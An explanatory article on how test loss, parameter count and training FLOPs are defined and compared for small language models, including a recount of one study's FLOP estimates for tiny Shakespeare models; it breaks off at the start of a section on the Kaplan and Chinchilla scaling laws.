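# Comparing small language models by test loss, parameter count and training compute

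## What test loss, parameter count and training FLOPs measure

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words, fragments of words, single characters or single bytes, depending on the tokenizer, the procedure that splits text into tokens. Most current language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of near-identical layers. Training adjusts a transformer's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, so that it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a large body of text.

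Bigger models trained for longer on more text nearly always predict better, so a good score alone is weak evidence that one design beats another. Researchers therefore report three numbers together. Test loss measures how well the model predicts text it did not train on. Parameter count is the number of trained weights. Training FLOPs are the floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications, performed during training. Papers use different conventions for all three, and the conventions differ enough to change which model looks better, especially when the models are small.

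### Test loss

To score a model, a researcher runs it over held-out text and notes, at each position, the probability $p$ it gave to the token that actually followed. The test loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over all $K$ positions:

$$L = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln p_i$$

Papers also call this the negative log-likelihood (NLL) or the cross-entropy. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The loss on a token is 0.69 nats if the model gave it a probability of one half, 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred, and zero if the model was certain of it. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens would have a loss of $\ln V$. That is 10.8 nats for the 50,257-token vocabulary used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an influential early study of how loss falls as models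 grow.

Perplexity is the exponential of the test loss in nats per token, so it carries the same information on a different scale. A loss of 2.04 nats is a perplexity of 7.7, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as an even choice among 7.7 tokens.

Both numbers hang on the tokenizer. A tokenizer with long tokens leaves fewer predictions to make per page, and each of them is harder, so its nats per token go up even if the model knows exactly as much about the language. Kaplan and colleagues warn that the constants in their own fits depend on vocabulary and tokenization and so "do not have a fundamental meaning". The usual remedy is to spread the loss over the bytes of the raw text instead. If a token covers $b$ bytes on average, then

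$$\text{BPB} = \frac{L}{\ln 2 \times b}$$

where BPB stands for bits per byte, and dividing by $\ln 2$ (0.693) turns nats into bits. BPB also has a concrete meaning: it is the size of the file that a compression program would produce if it used the model's probabilities to choose its codes. Raw text takes 8 bits per byte.

*Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) describes a contest that OpenAI scored in BPB. The contest's starting model reached 1.2244 BPB with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, which average about 2.4 bytes each. Its loss was therefore 1.2244 × 0.693 × 2.4, or about 2.04 nats per token. Many later entries used 8,192 tokens averaging about 3.7 bytes. At that length, the same 1.2244 BPB equals about 3.14 nats per token.

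| Bytes per token | BPB | Nats per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2244 | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| 2.4 | 1.2244 | 2.04 | 7.7 |
| 3.7 | 1.2244 | 3.14 | 23.1 |

All three models would compress a text to the same 15% of its original size, but anyone comparing the last column would conclude that the first model is ten times better than the third.

Bits per byte (BPB) corrects only for differences between tokenizers. BPB figures from different test texts are still not comparable, because some text is easier to predict. The loss also depends on how much text precedes each token. Kaplan and colleagues average the loss over a window of 1,024 tokens, and the first few tokens, which have almost no text before them, count as much as the last. A longer window would lower the average without any change to the weights.

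### Parameter count

A standard transformer layer of width $d$ (the length of the vector that carries each token through the network) has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block, which passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, has four $d \times d$ matrices. The feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, has two matrices of size $d \times 4d$. The layer therefore has $4d^2 + 8d^2 = 12d^2$ weights. GPT-2 small, the smallest model in the GPT-2 series that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of width 768, so its layers have about 85 million weights in total.

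The vocabulary adds to this count at both ends of the network. The input embedding table has one row of $d$ numbers per token, and an output matrix of the same size turns the final vector into one score per token. For GPT-2 small, each is 50,257 × 768, or 38.6 million weights, but the model uses one matrix for both, which is called weight tying. Position embeddings add another 0.8 million, so GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters with embeddings and 85 million without them.

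Kaplan and colleagues used the smaller count, which leaves out everything tied to the vocabulary, because it gave them cleaner trends. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, count every matrix the model multiplies by, which includes the output layer and excludes the input table. The choice of definition is one reason two well-known scaling laws disagreed. The remaining parameters, such as normalization weights, add less than 0.1% in all 16 of their models and can safely be ignored.

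The gap between the definitions shrinks as models get larger. In Porian and colleagues' smallest model, which has 3 layers of width 96 and a vocabulary of 50,432, the output layer holds 94% of the 5.2 million weights they count. In their largest model, which has 902 million weights, it holds 8%. The choice of definition can therefore change a tiny model's parameter count by a factor of fifteen, while hardly affecting a large model's.

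### Training FLOPs: the 6ND rule

Few papers measure the floating-point operations used in training. Most estimate them as $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting the operations per weight per token for a single weight matrix in one training step.

In the forward pass, the model multiplies a matrix $W$ with $r$ rows and $c$ columns by one token's vector $x$. It multiplies each entry of $W$ by an entry of $x$ and adds the product to a running sum. This takes two operations per weight, or $2rc$ in total.

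The backward pass works out how the loss would change if each weight changed, and it needs two products per matrix. The first carries the error signal back to the layer below by multiplying it by the transpose of $W$, which costs another $2rc$. The second multiplies each entry of the error signal by each entry of $x$ to get the gradient, the suggested change for every weight, and adds the result to the gradients from other tokens. That is again one multiplication and one addition per weight, $2rc$ more. The backward pass thus costs about twice the forward pass, and the matrix costs $6rc$ in total. Summing over all matrices gives $6N$ per token, and over the whole run

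$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $D$ counts tokens processed, so text that goes through the model twice counts twice.

An appendix to the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), sets out the same reasoning column by column. It counts two operations per active parameter in the forward pass, multiplies by three to account for the backward pass, and ignores attention. For the 12.85-billion-parameter model and 300 billion tokens, this gives 2.31 × 10²² FLOPs. A table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 2.25 × 10²⁰ FLOPs for a GPT-3 model of 125 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 small, trained on the same number of tokens. That is exactly six times 125 million times 300 billion. The GPT-3 figures were calculated with the rule, so the match doesn't independently confirm it. Several entries for LaMDA, Gopher and PaLM, three Google and DeepMind model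 families, also match $6ND$ to three digits, which would be very unlikely if they were measured totals.

#### When a weight works more or less than once

The derivation assumes that every weight is used exactly once per token. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained two kinds of model that break this assumption. Their mixture-of-experts models store many alternative feed-forward blocks and route each token through a few of them. The byte-level version at their 1B size stores 5.4 billion weights but uses about 1.0 billion per token, so applying the rule to the stored count would overstate the compute about fivefold. Their looped models send every token through the same stack of layers four times, so the stored count understates the compute of those layers by a factor of four. Counting each weight as many times as it is used per token corrects both errors.

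The input embedding table is a much more common exception. Looking up a token's row is mathematically a matrix multiplication by a vector that is zero everywhere except at one position, but programs copy the row instead. Kaplan and colleagues estimate about $4d$ operations per token for the embedding step and $2dV$ for the output layer, which must score every token in the vocabulary to produce probabilities. For GPT-2 small, that is about 3,000 operations for the embedding step and 77 million for the output layer. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both steps, yet the output layer takes about 25,000 times as many operations. It makes up about 31% of the forward pass, excluding attention's own matrix products.

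This is why using "total parameters" in the rule works tolerably for a model with tied weights but badly for a small model with untied weights. Porian and colleagues' smallest model has a separate input table of 4.8 million weights that it never multiplies by, so counting the table would nearly double the estimate.

#### The attention correction

The rule also misses some work that involves no weights at all. In the attention block, each token's query vector meets the key vector of every token in the context window, and the resulting scores then weight a sum of value vectors. With a context of $T$ tokens, the comparisons cost $2Td$ operations per token per layer and the weighted sum another $2Td$. Tripling the total for the backward pass gives $12Td$. For a model with $n$ layers,

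$$\text{FLOPs per token} \approx 6N + 12\,n\,d\,T$$

*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses this version and cites the report on Google's PaLM model as its source. It writes the width as the number of attention heads times the size of each head.

For GPT-2 small, with a context of 1,024 tokens, the first term is 6 × 124.4 million, or 747 million FLOPs per token. The second term, for attention, is 12 × 12 × 768 × 1,024, or 113 million, which adds about 15%.

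In *Architectural Trade-offs in Small Language Models Under Compute Constraints*, Bhatti (2025) trained a much smaller, character-level transformer on Shakespeare, with 3 layers, width 128, a context of 128 and a feed-forward width of 256. About 402,000 of its 430,785 parameters are in matrices used for multiplication. Assuming a prediction at every position, the first term is 6 × 402,000, or 2.41 million FLOPs per token, and the second is 12 × 3 × 128 × 128, or 0.59 million. Attention therefore adds about 25%.

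The percentage depends on the ratio of context to width and has little to do with size itself. In a standard layer the correction is $12dT$ against $6 \times 12d^2$, which simplifies to $T/6d$. With Bhatti's narrower feed-forward block it becomes $T/4d$, which is a quarter because $T$ equals $d$ in that model. Small models tend to be narrow, and researchers often give them the same context as large ones, so the plain rule tends to undercount their FLOPs by a larger percentage.

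Researchers disagree about the 12. A token in a language model can attend only backwards, so the attention work, averaged over positions, is half what it would be over the full window. The correction then becomes $6ndT$, which is about 8% for GPT-2 small and 12% for Bhatti's model. Porian and colleagues take this view and suggest that papers with the larger figure overlooked the point. But software that computes the full square of comparisons and then masks the forbidden half still does the full work, so the better constant depends on the code. With the smaller constant and a context of 2,048, Porian and colleagues' 16 models need between 10% and 21% more than $6N$. When they reran their analysis with attention included, they got much the same scaling behaviour, because an error that changes every model's count by a similar factor mostly cancels. The error doesn't cancel when the models have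 different shapes.

#### Estimates and measurements

Even the corrected formula calculates compute from a model's design. Kaplan and colleagues omit nonlinearities, biases and normalization. Wang and colleagues exclude embedding lookups, loss evaluation and optimizer updates, as is customary. These omissions make little difference for dense models of ordinary size. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted the operations in each component of Meta's Llama 2 7B, including attention and embeddings, and found a total 1.12 times the $6ND$ figure.

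FLOPs can also be counted with a profiler, which records what a program executes as it runs. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for the infrastructure that trains and serves large models, contains both estimated and profiled FLOPs. For traces from the PyTorch framework, its tool estimates FLOPs per token from the declared architecture. For traces from Google's TPU chips, it adds up the FLOPs that the XLA compiler's profiler attached to each recorded event. Both numbers go in a column with the same name, but only the second would reflect operations that the code runs and the architecture card omits. Most comparisons of small models use estimates, and Bhatti states that the study's FLOPs are approximations.

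Neither kind of count measures running time. An Nvidia A100 chip can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second in matrix multiplication, so by the formula it could train GPT-2 small on about 360,000 tokens per second. Real runs reach only a fraction of a chip's peak speed, and that fraction can differ between two models with equal FLOPs.

### From three numbers to one curve

With all three axes defined, the question is how they trade against each other. The usual answer is a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts test loss from size and data. The commonest form comes from the 2022 study behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model, and Faiz, Kaneda and colleagues (2023), in *LLMCarbon*, a tool for projecting the carbon footprint of language models, use it side by side with the $6ND$ rule:

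$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model or training set, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. The five constants come from fitting the formula to many training runs, and they hold only for the model family, kind of text and units used in those runs.

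Now fix a compute budget $C$. Since $C = 6ND$, choosing a size settles the amount of data, $D = C/6N$, and the loss becomes a function of $N$ alone:

$$L(N) = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

Small $N$ makes the middle term large. Large $N$ leaves too little compute for data and makes the last term large. The loss is therefore U-shaped in $N$, and at the bottom of the U the derivative is zero, which gives

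$$\alpha A N^{-\alpha} = \beta B D^{-\beta}$$

Solving for $N$ shows that the best size grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, and the best amount of data as $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$. At that point the data penalty is just $\alpha/\beta$ times the size penalty, so the whole reducible loss, everything above $E$, is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. Putting in the best $N$,

$$L_{\text{best}} - E \;\propto\; C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

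If both exponents were 0.18, for instance, the compute exponent would be 0.09. The compute exponent is always smaller than either of the other two because additional compute has to be divided between model size and data.

Published values of this exponent vary a good deal, mainly because of how the fits treat the irreducible loss $E$. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a pure power law with no irreducible loss and found 0.05. Porian and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off and found about 0.1. The coefficients Wang and colleagues fitted to their plain subword models give about 0.24. Subtracting $E$ from the loss leaves a smaller remainder, so the same drop in nats is a larger proportion of it, which makes the exponent larger. An exponent therefore means little without the $E$ fitted with it, and $E$ is an extrapolation to models nobody has trained.

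#### A sketch of two families

A model family is a set of models that share an architecture and training recipe but differ in size and training length. Suppose a researcher trains five sizes from one family with a budget of 10¹⁷ FLOPs each, using as much data as the budget allows. On a chart of test loss against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, the five results lie on a vertical line, and the lowest is the best for that budget. Repeating this at 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs makes an IsoFLOP sweep. The curve through the lowest point at each budget is the family's compute-optimal frontier, which falls and slowly flattens as compute increases.

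Porian and colleagues built their frontier using compute budgets that double from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs upwards, and interpolated to find the minimum of each U-shaped loss curve. They caution in a footnote that the loss at a given model size and data amount is in theory the lowest that any training recipe could reach, but in practice it is whatever one tuned configuration reached. If a model family is badly tuned, its frontier is too high, and nothing on the chart shows this.

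If a second family's frontier lies lower, the vertical distance between the curves is a gap in loss. The horizontal distance, which compares the compute needed to reach the same loss, is often easier to interpret. If the second family reaches 3.0 nats at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and the first needs 2 × 10¹⁸, the second has a compute-equivalent gain of 2 at that loss. Unless the curves are parallel, the gain is different at other losses, and if they cross, it falls below 1 past the crossing.

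Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". In one accounting in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), distilling a 500-million-parameter student to a loss of 2.4 took roughly three quarters of the compute of ordinary training, and distilling a 10-billion-parameter student to 2.2 took roughly half, so distillation reduced compute by factors of about 1.3 and 2. The paper labels that accounting as including the teacher's training, but a few lines earlier it reports that ordinary training is always more efficient when the teacher's training is counted, so the label is probably a mistake. The size of the gain, and even its direction, depends on whether $C$ includes the teacher's compute.

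Parameter count adds a third measure to loss and compute. One model dominates another if it is no higher on any of the three and lower on at least one. A model with 10 million parameters, 10¹⁷ training FLOPs and a loss of 3.2 dominates one with 12 million parameters, 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs and a loss of 3.3. It neither dominates nor is dominated by a model with 8 million parameters, 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs and a loss of 3.1, which is smaller and has a lower loss but took twice the compute to train.

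Wang and colleagues found that their byte models have lower BPB than their subword models at the same parameter count, but higher BPB at the same training compute. A byte model processes four or five times as many tokens for the same text, so it uses each weight more often, which helps it in the first comparison and hurts it in the second. The byte models also had two training aids that the subword models in the main comparison lacked, so part of their lead at equal parameter count comes from the training recipe. Changing how often the weights are used also affected the results. Looping the subword layers four times closed most of the gap, and mixture-of-experts layers improved the byte models in both comparisons.

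#### What one percent is worth

Because the compute exponent is small, small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. If the reducible loss falls as $C^{-0.09}$, doubling the compute lowers the reducible loss by only about 6%, and halving the reducible loss takes about 2,200 times the compute. A method that cuts the reducible loss by 1% is therefore equivalent to using about 1/0.09, or 11%, more compute (nearer 12% with exact compounding). At an exponent of 0.05, the same 1% cut is equivalent to about 20% more compute, and at 0.24, about 4% more.

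The percentage refers to reducible loss, which is the test loss minus a fitted floor. If a model scores 3.0 nats and the floor is 2.0, then 1% of the reducible loss is 0.01 nats, or about 0.33% of the reported loss. That is close to the noise. Porian and colleagues put the random variation of their loss estimates at about 0.002 nats on one dataset for losses below 3, and at 0.01 nats on another at a loss of 3. With a compute exponent near 0.09 and one nat of reducible loss, a difference of 0.002 nats corresponds to about 2% in compute, and 0.01 nats to about 11%.

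## Four tiny models trained on Shakespeare, and the FLOP formula that ranks them

Bhatti's December 2025 study, the source of the three-layer character model above, is about as small as a comparison of all three measures gets. Bhatti trained four language models on the same text, each more elaborate than the last, and reported the test loss, parameter count and approximate training FLOPs of each. The main conclusion is that models with attention beat a plain neural network per FLOP, even at this scale. That conclusion depends on the FLOP estimates, and the formula used to calculate them overestimates the compute of two of the four models by a factor of 128.

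The text is Tiny Shakespeare, which Andrej Karpathy released in 2015 with a small text-generating program. Many small studies use it, including *Compressing Transformer Language Models via Matrix Product Operator Decomposition* (2026), which reports that it has about 1.1 million characters and 65 distinct symbols. Each character is a token, so a model that has learned nothing has a loss of ln 65, or 4.17 nats.

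### Four models and one table

All four models read a window of 128 characters. The simplest, a linear model, turns the window into one long vector, with a segment for each character, and multiplies it by a single matrix to get 65 scores, one per possible next character. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds a hidden layer and a nonlinear function between the vector and the scores, so it can respond to combinations of characters. The third model has one attention block, and the fourth is the three-layer Transformer.

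Flattening the window into one vector requires many weights, because each position needs its own. If each character is a vector of 128 numbers, the flattened window has 16,384 entries, and a hidden layer of 256 units on top of it needs 4.2 million weights. A Transformer applies the same matrices at every position, so doubling the window's length would add no weights to its layers.

The published layer sizes add up to the Transformer's 430,785 weights. Each of the three layers has 132,480, the character table has 8,320, the table of position vectors 16,384, the output layer 8,385 and the final normalization step 256. The MLP has about ten times as many weights as the whole Transformer.

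The Transformer reached a test loss of 2.01 nats (a perplexity of 7.5), which was lower than the MLP's. In Bhatti's table, the Transformer also used about a seventh of the MLP's training FLOPs. If all three columns were right, the Transformer would have a lower loss, fewer weights and less training compute than the MLP.

### One use per window, or 128

Bhatti estimates training compute as 2 × parameters × tokens, counting all 128 characters of every window as tokens. The factor of two covers only the forward pass. Training takes about six operations per weight per use, as the derivation of the 6ND rule showed, so this factor alone makes the formula understate every model's compute threefold. This doesn't change the ranking, because the error is proportionally the same for every model.

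The main problem is the token count. A Transformer multiplies each weight matrix by each of the 128 character vectors in a window, so it uses each weight 128 times per window. The MLP's first matrix multiplies one long vector once to produce one hidden vector, which the next matrix multiplies once, so the MLP uses each weight once per window. Multiplying the MLP's weights by 128 tokens therefore overstates its compute by a factor of 128, and the same is true for the linear model.

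*Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, warns about this kind of slip. It notes that a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter only when the network doesn't share parameters, and that counting two per *connection* is safer. The guide gives the example of a convolutional network, which slides one small filter across a whole image and so does far more arithmetic than its parameter count suggests. A Transformer layer reuses its parameters across a text in much the same way. The guide also notes that some profilers count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, which can change the total by another factor of two.

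With $W$ training windows of $T$ = 128 characters, the corrected counts are

$$C_{\text{flattened}} \approx 6NW \qquad\qquad C_{\text{Transformer}} \approx 6N'TW + 12\,n\,d\,T^2 W$$

where $N'$ is the number of weights in the Transformer's layers, 393,216 without the biases and normalization weights, and the last term is the attention correction for $n$ layers of width $d$. The output layer adds almost nothing. The recounted figures below do not appear in Bhatti's paper. They come from its published layer sizes and these two formulas.

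| | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | about 4 million | 430,785 |
| Uses of each weight per window | 1 | 128 |
| FLOPs per window, Bhatti's formula | about 1 billion | 110 million |
| FLOPs per window, recounted | about 25 million | 302 million, or 378 million with attention |
| FLOPs for the whole run, recounted | about 4 × 10¹² | 6 to 8 × 10¹³ |

The Transformer does 12 to 15 times as much arithmetic per window as the MLP. It also trained on somewhat more windows, so over the whole run the ratio is 16 to 20. Bhatti's table instead shows the Transformer using seven times less compute than the MLP, a gap that would be ten without the extra windows. The published figures for the linear model and the MLP are both too high by a factor of about 43, after restoring the missing factor of three, while the one-block attention model's figure is too low by a factor of roughly three.

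The recount assumes that Bhatti scored only one prediction per window, for the character that follows the last one. The linear model and the MLP can only work this way, because they produce one set of scores from one vector. A Transformer can score a prediction at all 128 positions, and usually does. Scoring all of them hardly changes the FLOPs for the character models, because the output layer holds only 2% of the weights that the Transformer multiplies by. If only the last position is scored, the final layer can skip some of its calculations for the other 127, which would cut the total by about a quarter. The Transformer would still use 12 to 15 times as many FLOPs as the MLP.

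### What is left of the comparison

The loss and the parameter count don't depend on the FLOP formula, so the Transformer still predicted Shakespeare better with a tenth of the weights. The per-FLOP ranking doesn't hold, though. With the corrected FLOP counts, the Transformer is worse on training compute, so neither model is better on all three measures.

These results don't show that the MLP uses compute more efficiently than the Transformer. Testing this would require training the MLP for 16 to 20 times longer, or the Transformer on a sixteenth of the data, and comparing their losses at equal compute. The MLP might not gain much from the extra training, because it has about four weights for every character in the file, and models that large tend to memorize a text this short.

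*MiniGPT* (Joseph, 2026), a from-scratch teaching implementation, reports a Transformer with 10.77 million weights that reached its best validation loss on Tiny Shakespeare, 1.478 nats, after 1,750 of 5,000 training steps. Over the remaining 3,250 steps, which used nearly two thirds of the compute, its training loss fell from 1.10 to 0.61, but its validation loss rose by 0.23 nats to 1.71.

Bhatti's formula would have been correct for an experiment in which the MLP moved along the text one character at a time, making 128 separate predictions where the Transformer makes 128 in a single pass. The MLP would then use each of its 4 million weights 128 times, and the Transformer would need about a tenth as much compute per scored character. People use attention models largely because the work done on one position also serves all the later ones. Bhatti's conclusion may well hold for Transformers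 trained in the usual way. But if only the last position counted toward the loss, the Transformer in the table processed 128 positions and learned from one prediction.

That would also explain why its loss is so high. Joseph's smaller model is similar to Bhatti's, with the same width and window, four layers instead of three, and 826,433 weights. It trained for 3,000 steps of 32 windows each, with the loss computed at every position. At six operations per weight per character, training on 12.3 million characters took 6.1 × 10¹³ FLOPs, about as many as Bhatti's Transformer by the same formula. Its validation loss was 1.72 nats, compared with 2.01 for Bhatti's. Joseph used a fixed learning rate and no special tuning.

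The two studies split the text differently, and Joseph's model has nearly twice the weights, so the 0.29-nat gap isn't a clean comparison. The scoring should have favoured Bhatti, because a prediction at the end of a window has 128 characters of context, while Joseph's average includes predictions made after a single character. But the number of scored predictions favours Joseph. Dividing 6 × 10¹³ FLOPs by 302 million FLOPs per window gives Bhatti's Transformer about 200,000 windows, with one scored prediction each. Joseph's model had 12.3 million scored predictions, about sixty times as many, for the same amount of computation.

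Much smaller Transformers have also done better. *Reservoir Computing as a Language Model* (2025) compares Transformers with recurrent networks whose inner weights stay random, at sizes from about 15,000 to 155,000 trained weights. The largest Transformer reached a test loss of 1.67 on Shakespeare characters with little more than a third as many weights as Bhatti's. Character sets and splits vary between such papers, so the comparison is rough, but the 0.3-nat gap is probably too large for the split alone to explain.

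### The word-level runs

Bhatti repeated the exercise with words as tokens on two standard benchmarks, the Penn Treebank, which contains *Wall Street Journal* text, and WikiText-2, which contains Wikipedia articles. Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016) introduced WikiText-2 in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* as a more realistic replacement for the Penn Treebank. They report 929,590 training tokens and a vocabulary of 10,000 for the Penn Treebank, and about 2.09 million training tokens and a vocabulary of 33,278 for WikiText-2. Both use a single "unknown" token for rarer words.

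In Bhatti's table, the WikiText-2 run uses about three times as many FLOPs as the Penn Treebank run. Nearly all of that gap comes from the input table and the output layer, which grow with the vocabulary. If the word model keeps the character Transformer's three layers of width 128, those layers have about 0.4 million weights for either dataset. The input table and the output layer each need 128 weights per vocabulary word, so together they add about 2.6 million weights for the Penn Treebank and 8.5 million for WikiText-2. The totals are then about 3 million and 9 million, which matches the threefold difference in FLOPs.

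Most of those extra weights add little or no computation during training. The input table is only a lookup. If Bhatti scored only the last word, the output layer is used once per window, while the three layers process every word in it. With a window of 64 words, the layers perform 25.2 million weight-uses per window, and the output layer adds 1.3 million for the Penn Treebank and 4.3 million for WikiText-2. The threefold gap in weights therefore becomes a gap of roughly 10% in compute, or about 6% with a window of 128 words.

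The compute estimate for the word models depends heavily on the assumption about scoring. If Bhatti scored every position, the program would use the output layer at every word, and the WikiText-2 run would take about 2.8 times as much compute as the Penn Treebank run, close to the published ratio. The output layer was 2% of the working weights in the character model, but in a word model that scores every position it is three quarters of them for the Penn Treebank and more than nine tenths for WikiText-2. No formula based on the stored weight count can capture these differences, because they depend on the training code.

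The losses are a bigger problem than the compute. They were 6.19 nats on the Penn Treebank and 6.89 on WikiText-2, or perplexities of about 490 and 980. Published results on the same test sets are far lower, even for some very modest models.

The simplest is a 5-gram model, which doesn't train a network. It estimates the next word from how often each word followed the previous four in the training text, and falls back on shorter contexts when the long one is rare. In *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling*, Herel and Mikolov (2023) re-ran older models on both test sets, and their 5-gram model had perplexities of 141 and 219.

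The neural results come from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one word at a time and carry a memory vector forward. Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, trained one with two layers of 200 units as a weak baseline for their own method. It used no regularization, the techniques that keep a model from memorizing its training text. Judging by its layer sizes, it had about 4.6 million weights, the closest in size to Bhatti's word model. Its perplexity on the Penn Treebank was 114.5. Merity, Xiong and colleagues trained larger LSTMs with 20 million weights. Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, got stronger results by combining several regularization methods. The lowest single-model perplexities in Herel and Mikolov's re-run came from a later LSTM.

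| Model | Weights | Penn Treebank perplexity | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatti's word model | about 3 million / 9 million | about 490 | about 980 |
| 5-gram counts | none trained | 141 | 219 |
| LSTM, 2 × 200 units, unregularized (2014) | about 4.6 million | 114.5 | not tested |
| LSTM, 2 × 650 units (2016) | 20 million | 80.6 | 100.9 |
| LSTM, 3 layers, heavily regularized (2017) | 24 million / 33 million | 57.3 | 65.8 |
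| Best LSTM in the 2023 re-run | not listed | 52.4 | 58.0 |

Bhatti's word model has a loss 1.24 nats higher than word counting on the Penn Treebank and 1.50 nats higher on WikiText-2. It does better than guessing uniformly over the vocabulary, which would score 9.2 and 10.4 nats, but it captures much less about the text than a table of word counts does.

A small difference in the test data can't explain this. Bhatti's vocabularies are each one word short of the standard ones, most likely because the code dropped the token that marks the end of a line. That token makes up 3,690 of the 217,646 tokens in the WikiText-2 validation text, or 1.7%. Even if the strong 2017 LSTM predicted it perfectly, leaving it out would raise that model's loss by only about 0.07 nats.

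The 2014 LSTM also reached its score without an enormous amount of training compute. Its two recurrent layers use 640,000 weights per word, and its output layer uses another 2 million. At six operations per weight, over 13 passes through the training text, the run took about 1.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, about three times as many as Bhatti's character Transformer.

The more likely cause is again the number of scored predictions. Zaremba and colleagues scored every word, about 12 million over the run. A word model trained on only 200,000 windows, like the character Transformer, and scoring one word in each would have used about a fifth of the Penn Treebank's words as targets, or a tenth of WikiText-2's.

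Scoring only the last word of each window can still work. Merity, Xiong and colleagues did it with the LSTMs in the 2016 row of the table. They moved a 100-word window forward one word at a time, so that every word in the training text was eventually scored, and allowed up to 64 passes. They scored only the last word because, in ordinary LSTM training, the error signal for the early words in each window reaches back only a few steps. This meant processing about a hundred words for each scored word, which a comparison of training FLOPs should include.

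The word-level table is weak evidence about which architecture is better, because at a perplexity of 490 the results mostly reflect how far each run got before it stopped.

Bhatti reports that more depth or a longer context can hurt without enough optimization. That is plausible, but depth can hurt small models even after careful tuning. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, ran a large automatic search for good training settings for LSTMs of fixed size. With 10 million weights on WikiText-2, one layer reached a perplexity of 69.1, two layers 70.7 and four layers 74.3. With 24 million weights, the penalty for four layers was smaller, 67.6 against 65.9. A deeper model's worse score therefore doesn't by itself prove that its training was at fault.

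### Two baselines for one rotary test

Bhatti also tested rotary position embeddings, a technique common in large models. To tell positions apart, the character model adds a learned vector for each one. Rotary embeddings instead rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that grows with position, so the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Bhatti concludes from the test that techniques that work in large models don't necessarily work in small ones.

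The baseline Transformer, without rotary embeddings, has a test loss of 2.01 in the paper's main table and 1.974 in its rotary table. This 0.036-nat gap is as large as the effect attributed to rotary embeddings. It comes from either noise between runs with the same settings or an unreported change in settings, so the rotary test can't support a conclusion about rotary embeddings.

There is no single figure for how much identical runs usually differ. Porian and colleagues' noise estimates, given above, were 0.01 nats or less. Merity, Xiong and colleagues list an LSTM result from earlier work with a perplexity of 79.7 ± 0.1, where the ±0.1 is about 0.001 nats.

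*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight training runs of the same Transformer on web text, differing only in the random starting weights and the order of the data. Five runs ended with perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7, a spread of 0.036 nats, which equals the gap between Bhatti's two baselines. The other three runs failed, with perplexities of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The paper describes the training recipe as unremarkable.

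Five values drawn from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so the spread of those five runs implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.016 nats for a single run and 0.022 for the difference between two runs. If Bhatti's runs are equally noisy, the gap of 0.036 is 1.6 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. With three runs of each version, the same gap would be 2.8 standard errors and hard to attribute to chance. The five runs used a different model and different text, so Bhatti's noise could be smaller or larger, and measuring it would take repeated runs of the character model.

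Other studies on Tiny Shakespeare differ in how they handle variation between runs. *Compressing Transformer Language Models via Matrix Product Operator Decomposition* states that its figures come from single runs unless otherwise noted. The character-level experiments in *Sliding Networks* (2026) use three random seeds for each setting and report the standard deviation. Each seed fixes both the starting weights and the choice of training windows, and the paper states that the spread includes both sources of variation. Every version of the model uses the same three seeds, so two versions with the same seed see the same text in the same order. Subtracting one version's result from the other's therefore partly cancels the effect of which text was sampled.

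The rotary test would have needed six runs if done that way. Joseph's model, with about the same training compute, took 51 seconds on a single A100.

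## Why the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws disagreed

A subtle counting choice distorted the 2020 scaling study by Kaplan and colleagues, which examined how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. The study concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into a larger model, and companies planned their training runs around that conclusion from 2020 to 2022. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) concluded instead that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate.

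### Two studies, two recipes

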